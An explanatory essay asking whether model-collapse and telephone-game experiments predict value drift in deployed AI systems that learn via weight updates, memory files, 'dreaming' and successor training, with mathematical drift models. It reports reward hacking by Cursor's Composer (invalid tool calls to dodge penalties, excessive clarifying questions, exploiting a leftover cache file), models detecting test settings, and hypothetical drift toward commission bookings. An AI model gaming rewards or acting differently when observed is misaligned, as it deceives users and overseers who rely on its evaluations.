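# Do Model-Collapse and Telephone-Game Experiments Predict Value Drift in Deployed AI Systems?

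## What the laboratory results are taken to predict

Language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI assistants, learn from text, and until recently people wrote nearly all of it. Over the past few years, researchers have tested what happens when models work from the output of other models instead, round after round. They commonly find that small changes build up, so that a slant too slight to notice in one round becomes obvious after ten or fifty. Some writers take this as a forecast of how values will change in AI systems that keep learning, remembering and revising themselves after release. Most of the experiments did not measure values, and most did not involve systems in use, so the forecast needs a separate argument that the results apply to the values of deployed systems.

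### Two families of experiment

In one family of experiments, called recursive training, researchers train a model on data from an earlier model, use the new model to produce more data, and train the next model on that. Each round is a generation. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) did this with OPT-125M, a small language model from Meta, in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained it on Wikipedia articles, had it write continuations of passages from those articles, and trained its successor on the continuations. Given a passage about the builders of medieval church towers, the first model continued with text about church architecture, with some muddled dates. Given the same passage, the generation-nine model produced a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

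Shumailov and colleagues call this process model collapse. Rare material disappears first. Later, the output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has far less variety. Other researchers use the term differently. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions, some of which conflict.

A die can show much of the mechanism. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) suggest rolling a fair die ten times and then reweighting it to match the rolls. If no 2 came up, the new die can never roll a 2. Any given face has about a 16 percent chance of going missing in the first round, and there is about a 73 percent chance that at least one of the six will. The face is lost by chance, without anyone biasing the die, and no later round can bring it back.

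The other family of experiments keeps the model fixed and passes a text along a transmission chain, in which each agent receives the previous agent's output and produces its own version, as in the telephone game. Frederic Bartlett introduced the design in 1932 with human participants. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran it with language models for 50 generations. The first model received a human-written text, such as a scientific abstract, and an instruction, such as to rephrase it without changing the meaning. Each later model received the same instruction and only the previous model's version. The chains pulled a text's toxicity (how rude or disrespectful it was) towards a common level more strongly than they pulled its length.

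### Why the results worry people

A conventional model doesn't change between releases, so the model people use in month six is the one its developer tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* contrasts this with a coding assistant whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) update whenever a user accepts or rejects a suggestion, so that by month six it is no longer the model that was evaluated.

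Memory may have a similar effect without changing the model's weights. In *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal describe a scenario in which an agent gets long-term memory so that it can learn about new research topics for months, and the memory also changes its propensities. They call the general worry the Alignment Drift Hypothesis, which holds that a system that starts out aligned (roughly, pursuing what its developers intend) will generally become misaligned after enough successive modifications, even if those modifications select for alignment according to a fixed, unreliable metric. They do not think the hypothesis always holds.

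Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, make the much stronger claim that a society of AI agents which keeps learning from its own outputs, in isolation, must irreversibly lose safety. They define safety as how close a system's outputs are to those that human standards would favour. Isolation here means that, given the system's present state, its next state does not depend on the human standard at all. So even if the proof is correct, it does not apply to a system whose users complain, or whose developer retests it and rolls back a bad update.

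### What counts as value drift

Value drift is a change, after release, in what an AI system favours when considerations conflict, as shown by its words or actions. The definition specifies conflict because nearly every assistant favours both honesty and kindness. Its response when the two conflict, such as when a user shares a bad poem and says their daughter wrote it, reveals more about its values.

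Loss of ability does not count as value drift. The jackrabbit model had become incompetent, so we can't tell what it favoured. A new conclusion based on new facts does not count either. An assistant that stops recommending a drug after a safety recall still has the same values. Drift is also not bad by definition, since a system could end up with better values than it had at release.

Researchers do not all use the term this way. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracks changes in models' support, opposition or neutrality on topics such as climate change during post-training, before release. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) compares a simulated persona's value position in its first two conversations with its position over the whole history. The second study is closer to the concern about deployed systems because it follows an agent through repeated interactions, though these are simulated.

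A system's stated values can also differ from its behavioural values, the ones its choices reveal. Suppose a travel assistant with a memory of past bookings tells anyone who asks that it puts the customer's budget first. In January, when it is offered a choice between a cheap flight and a more expensive one that pays a commission, it books the cheap one nine times in ten. In July it gives the same answer about its priorities but books the cheap one six times in ten. Researchers would find this drift in the booking log but not by interviewing the assistant. Conversely, an assistant might rewrite its mission statement in grander terms and book just as before.

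Even stated values are hard to measure. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), models rewrote their own prompts, the standing instructions they run on. One analysis searched the prompts for value words and treated the resulting rates as upper bounds, because related words can trigger a match. A stricter analysis counted a value only where the model presented it as something to aim for, and excluded values that appeared only as operating rules. Both analyses examined only what the models wrote and did not observe their choices.

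*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 studies and advises regulators to put behavioural tests of deception ahead of self-report. Behavioural tests seem preferable for drift too, but the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use. The travel assistant could therefore pass the same test in January and July even if it had begun to treat actual customers differently.

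### What it takes for a result to carry over

Social scientists call this problem external validity. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) quotes the definition by William Shadish, Thomas Cook and Donald Campbell, who meant the extent to which a causal relationship holds across changes in persons, settings, treatments and outcomes. For chains of models, these correspond to the learner, the deployment setting, the update procedure and the measure.

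| | Shumailov and colleagues | Perez and colleagues | The imagined travel assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner | A small text-completion model | Chat models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 | A much larger model with safety training |
| Deployment setting | Wikipedia text, no users | One fixed instruction, no users | Customers, airlines, a running business |
| Update procedure | Training on the predecessor's output | Rewriting the predecessor's text | Saving notes from past bookings |
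| Measure | How well the model predicts real Wikipedia text | Toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length of the text | Which flight it books when price and commission conflict |

The bottom row probably requires the largest extrapolation, because predicting Wikipedia text is not a value and the toxicity of a passage is at best distantly related to one.

*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) would classify part of this table differently. It treats a smaller stand-in model as a threat to external validity that only further experiments at larger scale can resolve. A stand-in treatment or measure raises a different problem, because the experiment may capture the wrong effect from the start. In the paper's example, privacy researchers fine-tune a finished model on private data over several passes, but they want to learn about data that a model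 sees once, during its main training. Repetition makes models memorise more, so these experiments tend to overestimate leakage. A chain that retrains a model only on its own output could mislead about value drift in much the same way.

None of the 19 studies that Uuk and colleagues reviewed had high external validity, and they suspect that no responsible study of the most dangerous properties could. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends treating a single study as informative about one specific configuration. This is more useful than discarding the results, since one can then ask how much of each result transfers.

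A laboratory result can be taken to predict that the same mechanism operates outside the laboratory, that the change there also has the same direction, or that it has the same size as well. Each claim is stronger than the one before. *External Validity and Evidence Accumulation* (Slough and Tyson, 2024) bases its whole account of combining evidence across contexts on mechanisms. *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments* (Kessler and Vesterlund, 2015) argues that most laboratory work in economics is meant to predict only direction, and that nobody expects the revenue gap between two auction formats in a laboratory to match the gap in a real sale. For direction to carry over, the outcome must always move in one direction as the cause increases, and no other difference between the laboratory and the world may reverse the relationship. For size to carry over, the effect must also be linear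 and must not depend on those other differences.

The travel assistant shows how one of these claims can hold when the others fail. If it periodically condenses its notes, each summary keeps only some of what came before, and a consideration that rarely comes up, such as wheelchair access, can drop out by the same mechanism that removes a face from the die. But customers who need wheelchair access will keep mentioning it, so the consideration may return as fast as it disappears. If it does, there is no net change, and neither the direction nor the size of the laboratory result carries over.

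### Three shapes on a graph

A graph could plot one value against time, such as the share of conflicts in which the travel assistant books the cheaper flight. It would show many copies of the system, some starting at 90 percent and some at 50.

If the value follows a random walk, meaning its steps have no preferred direction, the lines of copies grow less alike while their average stays roughly the same. A laboratory result could then predict the widening spread in deployed systems, but not a direction of drift.

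With an attractor, the lines from 90 and the lines from 50 bend towards the same level, perhaps 70, and flatten out there. After a while, you can't tell where a copy started from its position. The "neither" prediction covers the remaining possibilities. The lines might jitter in a narrow band around their starting points, jump once when the developer ships an update and then hold, or follow changes in what customers want.

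A single chain that slides from 90 to 60 fits any of these explanations, so experiments need several runs and several starting points. Collapse is also easily mistaken for an attractor. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that in a simple mathematical case from the work on model collapse, the variety within a chain shrinks to nothing while its average drifts at random, so each chain settles on a different answer. Druck and Smith saw something like this when they had a model repeatedly consult articles based on its own answers about the best streamers on Twitch, a video site. Different names survived across nine runs of the same question.

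Whether values drift at random or towards an attractor affects what one would do about it. Restoring a saved copy undoes random drift, and comparing copies with each other helps to detect it, but if there is an attractor, the restored copy will drift towards it again. *The Narcissus Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that recursive training on text from human–model interactions would produce one such attractor, a bias towards social desirability. According to its conclusion, the idea remains conceptual and other traits might also act as attractors. Either a random walk out of the acceptable region or an attractor outside that region would satisfy the Alignment Drift Hypothesis.

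### Five points of comparison

A laboratory chain may differ from a deployed system in what each generation passes to the next. In recursive training, each generation passes on a dataset, which shapes the next model's weights. In the telephone game, it passes on a single text and the weights never change, so however far the text drifts, each model would still show the same values in a fresh conversation. A deployed system might pass on weights, notes, its own instructions or some mixture of these.

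Data from outside matters just as much. Shumailov and colleagues found only minor degradation when they kept a random 10 percent of the original data in each generation. Schaeffer and colleagues object more broadly to experiments that replace all the data every round, since developers don't discard existing data after training a model. But such anchor data may not affect values the way it affects fluency, because fresh text from people brings in those people's values, which may differ from the ones the system started with.

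Another factor is selection, which keeps some outputs and drops others before they shape the next generation. *Technohybridism* (2026) contrasts the closed technical loop of the collapse experiments with an open social loop, in which machine-written contributions persist only if people or institutions accept them. Selection can keep a value stable or change it, for instance if users reward flattery. Clymer and colleagues worry about processes that select for alignment but measure it badly.

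Another difference is that a telephone chain has one agent per link, while a popular assistant runs as a great many copies at once. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes goals and values spreading between copies through shared memory banks. Sharing might average out chance changes in individual copies, or it might spread one copy's change to all of them.

Finally, the results cover different numbers of steps. The church-tower example comes from nine generations, the telephone chains ran for 50, and Shumailov and colleagues state most of their theory for the limit of infinitely many. In a deployed system, it is unclear what counts as a step. One generation might correspond to a conversation, a nightly memory cleanup or a new round of training, so 50 generations could take an afternoon or several decades.

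## How deployed systems change after release

Developers already sell systems that change after release. Some adjust a model's weights based on how users react to it. Some let the model keep notes in files between sessions, and some schedule a separate process that rereads old sessions and rewrites the notes. Developers also train new models partly on text that older models wrote, so new models can pick up the older models' habits.

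### Weights and memory

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, sort learning systems by where they store what they learn. It can stay in the conversation until the session ends, in an external store that later sessions read, or in the model's weights. They exclude new model versions because a release is a one-off act by the developer, not a continuous adaptation to experience. A new model can still inherit values from the old one, though, if it was trained on the old one's text.

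According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the difference between weights and memory matters for safety because someone can delete a harmful memory, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. Safety training is also stored in the same weights as everything else, so an update that teaches a model about new software could weaken its refusals. The developer can restore an older copy of the weights, but the model then loses anything useful it has learned since.

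Memory is easier to repair only if someone notices the problem. Suppose the travel assistant saves a note that a customer gets impatient with questions about budget. The note looks harmless, so probably nobody would delete it until they had connected it to the expensive bookings that followed. The note affects only one customer, though, while a change to shared weights affects everyone who uses the model.

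### Cursor's five-hour loop

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has published the most detailed account of learning from live use. It began with Tab, a feature that suggests the programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain how they trained Tab with reinforcement learning (RL), which makes rewarded behaviour more likely and penalised behaviour less likely.

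In the developers' simplified version of the reward, a suggestion earns 0.75 if the user accepts it and loses 0.25 if the user rejects it, while showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by showing a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is at least 25 percent. The developers chose that threshold, and so chose how readily Tab makes suggestions.

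The new model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1 percent (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Users would apparently have rejected most of the suggestions it no longer made, so this looks more like better selection of suggestions than a change in values.

In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described a similar loop for Composer, Cursor's model for longer tasks, which reads files, runs commands and edits code. Cursor had been training Composer in simulated coding environments. The team turned to real use because a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. One cycle has five steps:

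1. Users work with the current version of Composer, and Cursor collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from these interactions.
2. Software turns the users' responses into rewards.
3. Cursor calculates how to adjust all the model's weights in light of the rewards, which produces a new version.
4. Cursor runs the new version through its evaluations to check for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the new version, and people's use of it supplies the data for the next cycle.

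The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day, which keeps the training data recent. This kind of training works best on data from the version it is updating, and older data increases the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

Like the models in the collapse experiments, Composer learns from its own output, but it does not imitate all of it. Users' reactions determine whether an output becomes more or less likely, so mistakes that annoy users should become rarer.

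Cursor evaluated the results with A/B tests, which give different versions to different users and compare the outcomes. For Composer 1.5, the agent's edits survived in the codebase 2.28 percent more often, users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and latency (the wait for a response) fell by 10.3 percent. Jackson and colleagues don't report how many users took part or how many updates the comparison covered, so readers can't calculate a change per generation. The measures also provide little evidence about values, because a model could improve on all three while becoming less honest about what it had done.

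The evaluations in step 4 come a little closer. The main one, CursorBench, consists of tasks from Cursor engineers' coding sessions. According to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company also tests how the model handles ambiguous requests, whether it follows instructions, and whether it leaves the code alone when a user has only asked a question. In this last test, doing more for the user does conflict with staying within the request.

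These checks could still miss a slow drift. Cursor regularly updates CursorBench as its users' work changes. Tasks in the third edition involve more than twice as many files and lines of code as those in earlier editions, so scores from different editions are not comparable. Jackson and colleagues describe the check as a guard against a new version that is worse than the previous one. A loss too small to detect in one cycle could pass, and the same loss could occur again in the next. Comparing every version with the original release on a fixed set of tests would catch the accumulated loss.

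Still, Composer's weights stay fixed between deployments, and each version goes through Cursor's tests before it reaches users. This is closer to a very fast version of an ordinary release cycle than to the coding assistant that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative imagined, whose weights change while people are using it. At Composer's pace, an outside evaluator who needs a week to test a model would be dozens of versions behind.

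SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026), and renamed it Grok Build at the end of November. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Grok Build keeps Cursor's agent harness, the software that connects a model to files and tools. The March account of Composer predates the sale, and models in Grok Build may be trained differently.

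### Two gaps in the reward

Jackson and colleagues also describe two cases of reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. One was caused by a rule for cleaning training data. Composer calls tools to do things like read a file, and Cursor originally discarded any example that contained an invalid call. Composer could therefore avoid a possible penalty for failing a task by making an invalid call, and it learned to do this on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping the invalid calls and counting them as negative examples. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how they noticed the problem.

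In the other case, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made and it incurred no penalty for code it didn't write. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed. Without intervention, the rate of editing would have dropped steeply. Cursor's staff caught the change through monitoring and altered the reward to stabilise the behaviour.

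The clarifying questions fit the definition of value drift fairly well. When attempting a risky edit conflicted with avoiding a penalty, Composer increasingly avoided the penalty. The reward pushed in the same direction every time, so the drift was not a random walk. It also didn't resemble model collapse, and an experiment that retrains a model on its own text, with no reward, could not have produced it.

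Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking a bigger risk but also makes it harder for a model to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users want their work done, so each attempted hack becomes, in effect, a bug report. They add that a model that earns more reward is a better model if the reward truly captures what users want.

The argument depends mostly on that "if". Users' responses were already part of the training signal when Composer began asking too many questions, yet the habit spread until staff intervened. The argument is even weaker when users like the change. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes a hypothetical coding assistant that refuses some requests about security flaws. Users push back, many for legitimate reasons, and are more satisfied when the assistant gives in. Over thousands of conversations,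 it learns to refuse less, and users seem unlikely to report that as a bug.

### Notes that agents keep

Memory files are a simpler way for deployed systems to change. Other companies use Anthropic's Managed Agents service to build agents that write to a memory store as they work. In Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, one customer reports that agents checking documents used this memory to record common problems, including some that the staff had not thought of, and that checking became 30 percent faster. OpenAI's coding agent Codex and another agent, OpenClaw, keep their notes in plain text files, which the blogger Manton Reece (2026) considers fairly transparent compared with ChatGPT's memory.

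An agent may also depend on its own notes within a single task. When a task outgrows the amount of text Composer 2 can handle at once, the model writes a summary and continues from it, often several times on hard tasks. This creates a short transmission chain inside a commercial product. But unlike the models in Perez and colleagues' telephone chains, Composer 2 was trained to summarise. Training rewards every summary in a chain based on the final result, which makes summaries that lose critical information less likely.

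This training protects only information that affects the reward. For example, a user might mention in passing that a colleague is touchy about his part of the code. If the reward never depends on the colleague's feelings, the training does not reinforce keeping that remark in the summary.

### Dreaming

*Dreams*, Anthropic's documentation for a solution it calls dreaming, explains that the notes agents write as they work tend to accumulate duplicates, contradictions and outdated entries over many sessions. Anthropic introduced dreaming on 6 May 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents 'dream'* (2026).

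A dream uses one memory store and the transcripts of 1 to 100 past sessions. A Claude model that the developer chooses reads them and writes a new store, merging duplicates, replacing outdated or contradicted entries with the latest value, and adding patterns it found in the transcripts. This takes minutes to a few hours and doesn't change any model's weights.

Developers can add instructions, such as to focus on coding-style preferences and ignore one-off debugging notes. These instructions shape the overall result but generally can't change a particular sentence. To do that, developers have to edit the new store directly.

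Human review is optional. A dream produces a new memory store without altering the original, so a developer can read the new store before attaching it to future sessions or discarding it. But Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) also describes an option to let dreaming update memory automatically. Based on the documentation, this presumably means that software attaches each new store as soon as it is ready. The old store remains available unless someone deletes it.

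The June 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Dreams* listed three models that could run a dream, and the current edition lists ten. The feature's design has changed little. Dreaming is still a research preview, and it still writes to a separate store.

Most of the reported benefits concern competence. Harvey, a legal software company, found that its agents completed about six times as many tasks in its tests once they could remember workarounds for particular file types and tools. The same process could also change an agent's priorities. For example, a law firm's store might include a rule to check with a partner before sending a draft to the other side. If a partner in a hurry tells the agent to skip the check one evening, and the next dream treats that instruction as the latest value, the one-time exception would replace the rule. Because dreaming can combine lessons from several agents, the new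 rule might also reach agents that never worked with that partner.

OpenAI has a process for ChatGPT that is also called dreaming. It works in the background and draws on many conversations without being asked to remember anything. ChatGPT's earlier saved memories, which date from 2024, depended on explicit cues such as a request to remember a trip, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT 記憶功能的更穩固基礎* (2026), the Chinese version of its announcement. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* reports that dreaming writes a prose profile of the user under headings such as work, hobbies and travel. After a July trip to Singapore, for instance, it rewrites the memory of a planned trip as a past one.

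*ChatGPT's Dreaming moves context engineering into the product default* (The Context, 2026) explains that users can read and edit a summary of these memories and tell ChatGPT which topics to raise. However, they might not do so until a memory has influenced some answers, whereas a developer using Anthropic's version can check memories before they are used. OpenAI judges the memory by whether it carries useful context forward, follows the user's preferences and stays up to date. A system could meet all three criteria and still become more deferential each month.

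### Models that teach their successors

In the fourth channel, one model's outputs become training data for the next. According to handyai's *Model Drop*, Grok 4.5, a model from SpaceX's AI division, was trained on trillions of tokens of developers' interactions in Cursor. Grok 4.6's developers then used Grok 4.5 to write training examples in science, software engineering and office work, as Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6* explains. Grok 4.6 learned to imitate these examples in a stage called supervised fine-tuning.

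Of the commercial examples, this step most closely resembles Shumailov and colleagues' procedure, since one model learns to reproduce what another wrote. But Grok 4.6 also trained on engineering data and then went through reinforcement learning on a wide range of tasks. The developers also used model-based checks to remove problematic examples, though a checking model with the same blind spots as Grok 4.5 would miss the faults that Grok 4.5 was most likely to pass on.

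A successor doesn't have to inherit its predecessor's weights. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* states that Composer 2.5 started from the same checkpoint as Composer 2, Moonshot's openly available Kimi K2.5 model. Grok 4.7 started from a new and larger base model than Grok 4.6, according to Cursor's product page *Grok 4.7 の紹介*. Starting over this way should remove anything that live training did to the older model's weights, but it doesn't remove habits that survive in the training examples.

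Synthetic training data can also introduce new problems. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it used for Composer 2. In one type of task, an agent removes a feature from a working program, and the model has to rebuild it. Composer 2.5 once used a leftover cache file to work out what the deleted function had looked like. Cursor discovered this shortcut with monitoring tools.

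### How closed the loops are

The table compares the four channels on the points that separate laboratory chains from deployed systems.

| | Weight updates (Composer) | Memory files (Managed Agents) | Scheduled reflection (dreaming) | Successor models (Grok 4.5 to 4.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each generation passes on | Adjusted weights | Notes | A rewritten set of notes | Example transcripts, sometimes weights |
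| Data from outside | Users' requests, code and reactions | Users' requests, documents, results from tools | Whatever users and tools contributed to 1–100 sessions | Engineering data, new tasks, sometimes a new base model |
| Selection | Rewards, then evaluations | The agent picks what to record, and people can edit it | A model picks what to keep, with optional human review | Model-based checks, then rewards |
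| Copies | One version serves many users | One agent, or several that share a store | Several agents' sessions can feed one store | One model's output shapes a model for all users |
| Length of a step | About five hours | A session or less | Whatever schedule the developer sets | The time between releases, often months |

None of these is a closed loop in which a model learns only from its own unfiltered output. Users' reactions to Composer's output help determine how that output affects the weights. Memory files include content from outside requests and documents. A dream needs at least one session transcript, so it can't run on old notes alone. The examples for Grok 4.6 were filtered and made up only part of its training.

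Automatic dreaming probably comes closest to the conditions in these experiments. For example, a group of Claude agents might pass work to each other overnight, while software attaches each new memory store without anyone reading it. Claude models write most of the transcripts, influenced by notes from the previous dream, and a Claude model decides which notes to keep. Almost all the outside data comes from tools, such as an error message when a program fails to run. An error message can correct a false note about a file format, but not a note that the firm cares more about speed than about checking with a partner.

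## Three mathematical models of a drifting value

A researcher could ask a model many questions on which candour and comfort conflict, and score each answer from 0 (all comfort) to 10 (all candour). The average score would represent the model's value, and the spread would measure how much its answers vary. Expressing the value as a number makes it possible to calculate how it changes along a chain of learners. The result depends on whether the learners only copy what they observe, have expectations of their own, or keep receiving data from outside the chain.

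Most of the examples below use 100 answers per generation. Developers train weights on far more data, but one of Anthropic's dreams can process at most 100 sessions.

### Copying a sample

In the simplest chain, a model produces n answers, and its successor takes on the average and the spread of those answers. The successor then produces n answers of its own, and so on. Assume that the scores follow a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve. Two numbers describe it completely: the mean, and the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. (The standard deviation is the square root of the variance.)

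Each generation changes both numbers:

1. The average of n answers misses the model's true mean by a random amount. If the model's variance is v, this miss has variance v/n. It is as likely to be upward as downward.
2. The successor adopts the sample average as its own mean, including the miss.
3. The successor also has to estimate the variance. The maximum-likelihood estimate, which picks the bell curve that makes the sample most probable, averages the squared distances from the sample's own mean. That mean sits in the middle of the sample, so the distances come out slightly too small. On average, the variance shrinks by a factor of 1 − 1/n.

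If the first model has variance s², the expected variance after t generations is s²(1 − 1/n)^t, and the next step in the mean has that variance divided by n. The steps are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to a geometric series:

variance of the mean's displacement after T generations = s²[1 − (1 − 1/n)^T]

With n = 100, the standard deviation of the displacement is 0.31 times the original standard deviation after 10 generations, 0.80 times after 100 and 1.00 times after 1,000. It hardly grows after that because the answers have become almost identical, so each new sample has almost the same average as the last. Each chain settles at its own random point near the starting value.

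A larger sample delays this but doesn't change the limit. With n = 10,000, the displacement after 1,000 generations is only 0.31, but the expression in brackets still approaches 1. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) proves that the time the spread takes to vanish grows roughly in proportion to n.

Changing the third step slightly seems to produce a completely different result. Statisticians often divide the sum of squared distances by n − 1 instead of n, which corrects the shortfall and makes the estimate unbiased. The expected variance then stays at s², the steps stay the same size on average, and the displacement has variance Ts²/n. For n = 100, that is a standard deviation of 0.32 after 10 generations, 1.00 after 100 and 3.16 after 1,000, and it grows without limit. *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters*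 (2025) reports a general result of this kind, in which the expected squared error of a recursively trained model goes to infinity. Kanabar and Gastpar (2025), in *Model non-collapse*, write that when a chain discards old data, its estimates behave "essentially like unreinforced random walks".

But Suresh and colleagues prove that almost every chain eventually loses all its spread and settles at a finite value, even with the unbiased estimator. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, and repeated multiplication by such factors shrinks the variance of most chains. For example, a gain of 50 percent followed by a loss of 50 percent leaves 75 percent. With n = 100, the median chain has less than 1 percent of its original standard deviation left after 1,000 generations, while about one chain in 80 has more than it started with. These few chains keep the expected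 variance constant, and their huge steps make the expected squared displacement grow.

For large n, half of the chains with the unbiased estimator end within about 0.8 original standard deviations of their starting point, compared with about 0.5 for maximum likelihood. The choice of estimator therefore matters a lot for the rare extremes and much less for an ordinary chain. In this model, the expected error can diverge without every copy of a system drifting further and further away.

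### Yes-or-no answers

A share, such as the percentage of answers that put candour above comfort, must lie between 0 and 100, so a bell curve describes it poorly. The same chain also works with answers that are either candid or not. Each model gives n answers, each candid with probability p, and the next model's p is the fraction of those answers that were candid.

Population geneticists call this the Wright–Fisher model and use it for a gene variant that neither helps nor harms its carriers, in a population of constant size. *Structural Drift* (Crutchfield and Whalen, 2012) applies the idea to the telephone game, with a chain of learners who each estimate the bias of a coin from the previous learner's flips. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) shows that unfiltered reuse of text follows the Wright–Fisher model exactly if the text generator tracks only how often each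 word occurs.

The successor's share equals p on average, so the expected share never changes. But if all n answers happen to be candid, or none are, the share can no longer change, just as the die can't regain a lost face. Every chain eventually reaches one of these two states. Because the expected share stays at its starting value, the probability of ending at 100 percent equals the starting share. A trait that starts in 90 percent of answers therefore becomes universal with probability 0.9 and vanishes with probability 0.1.

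With n = 100, this takes about 65 generations on average. If a developer let ten such copies drift for long enough without intervening, about nine would end up always candid and about one never candid. The average rate of candor across the copies would still be about 90 percent, though no individual copy would be candid 90 percent of the time.

Rare traits are more likely to disappear in the short run. A bound from Suresh and colleagues gives a trait found in 20 of 100 answers at least a 97 percent chance of surviving ten generations, and a trait found in 2 of 100 at least a 29 percent chance.

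Keeping part of the previous generation's data slows the random walk. In Riis's version, each generation replaces only a fraction of a text collection, and the variance of each step is proportional to the square of that fraction. If the new batch stays the same size, replacing half the collection instead of all of it cuts the variance to a quarter. The expected change is still zero, though, so nothing pulls the share back to its earlier value, and the data each generation keeps comes from a collection that has already drifted.

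### Learners with expectations

The learners described so far adopt whatever they observe. A language model doesn't, because its earlier training makes some patterns easier to pick up than others. Bayesian statistics represents such leanings as a prior, the probabilities a learner assigns to hypotheses before it sees any data. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the data to give the posterior, the learner's updated probabilities.

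Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, analysed chains of Bayesian learners to explain why human languages share features. Each learner observes data from the previous learner, chooses a hypothesis about the language that produced the data, and produces data for the next. They proved that if learners choose each hypothesis at random in proportion to its posterior probability, then as the chain grows, the chance that the latest learner holds a given hypothesis converges to that hypothesis's prior probability, whatever the first learner believed.

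To prove this, suppose that the hypotheses in one generation occur with their prior probabilities. The data they produce then follow the distribution that a learner with that prior expects. A learner's posterior, averaged over the data it expects, equals its prior, so the next generation's hypotheses also occur with their prior probabilities. The chain therefore leaves this distribution unchanged, and if it can get from any hypothesis to any other, it converges to this distribution from any starting point. Intuitively, the influence of the first learner's data fades because they enter the chain only once, while every generation applies the prior again.

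*Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* describes the resulting "stationary distribution" as what one expects to see once the first learner's influence has worn off. This distribution is an attractor for a whole population of chains. The frequencies of the hypotheses settle down across the population, but individual chains may keep moving between hypotheses.

The outcome depends heavily on how learners choose a hypothesis. Griffiths and Kalish also consider learners who always pick the one with the highest posterior probability. In one of their examples, adapted here by replacing two languages with two policies, each teacher puts either candour or comfort first. Each learner observes a single response and infers its teacher's policy. In half of all situations, the two policies call for the same response, so the learner finds out nothing. In the other half, the teacher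 follows its policy 95 percent of the time. Every learner has a prior of 60 percent for candour.

If the learners sample from their posteriors, candour settles at 60 percent. If they pick the most likely hypothesis, it settles at about 95 percent, mostly because a learner who has found out nothing chooses candour every time instead of 60 percent of the time. Any prior between 50 and 95 percent leads to the same result, so a barely noticeable preference would have the same long-run effect as a strong one.

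It is unclear which kind of learner a language model resembles. Griffiths and Kalish note that gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, can be seen as picking the most likely hypothesis. If that holds for large language models, retraining chains could exaggerate the models' leanings and not just reveal them.

### How fast a prior takes over

Reali and Griffiths (2009), in *The evolution of frequency distributions*, worked out the case in which learners estimate a share, such as how often people use one of two names for an object. Their prior is a beta distribution, which has the same effect as adding some imaginary observations to the real ones. A learner who observes x cases out of n, with a prior worth α observations split evenly between the two options, arrives at an average estimate of

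(x + α/2) / (n + α)

Suppose each learner has a prior centred on 50 percent and worth 10 observations, and sees a sample of 100 answers. A learner who sees 90 candid answers estimates the candid share at 95/110, or 86.4 percent. The gap from 50 percent has shrunk from 40 points to 36.4, and in each later generation it is multiplied by 10/11 on average, so it halves about every seven generations. A chain that starts at 90 percent will be at about 70 percent after seven generations and 55 percent after 22.

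This pull would be hard to notice in a single generation, because the expected shift is 3.6 points and the random error in a sample of 100 answers at 90 percent has a standard deviation of 3 points. Similarly, people in Reali and Griffiths's experiments seemed to reproduce the frequencies they had seen, and their preference for using one name consistently became clear only after a few generations. *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* describes another chain experiment in which adults with only weak preferences of this kind gradually removed all the unpredictable variation from a miniature language.

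When learners sample from their posteriors, more data slows the change but doesn't alter where it ends. With 1,000 answers per generation and the same prior, the chain still approaches 50 percent, but the gap takes about 70 generations to halve.

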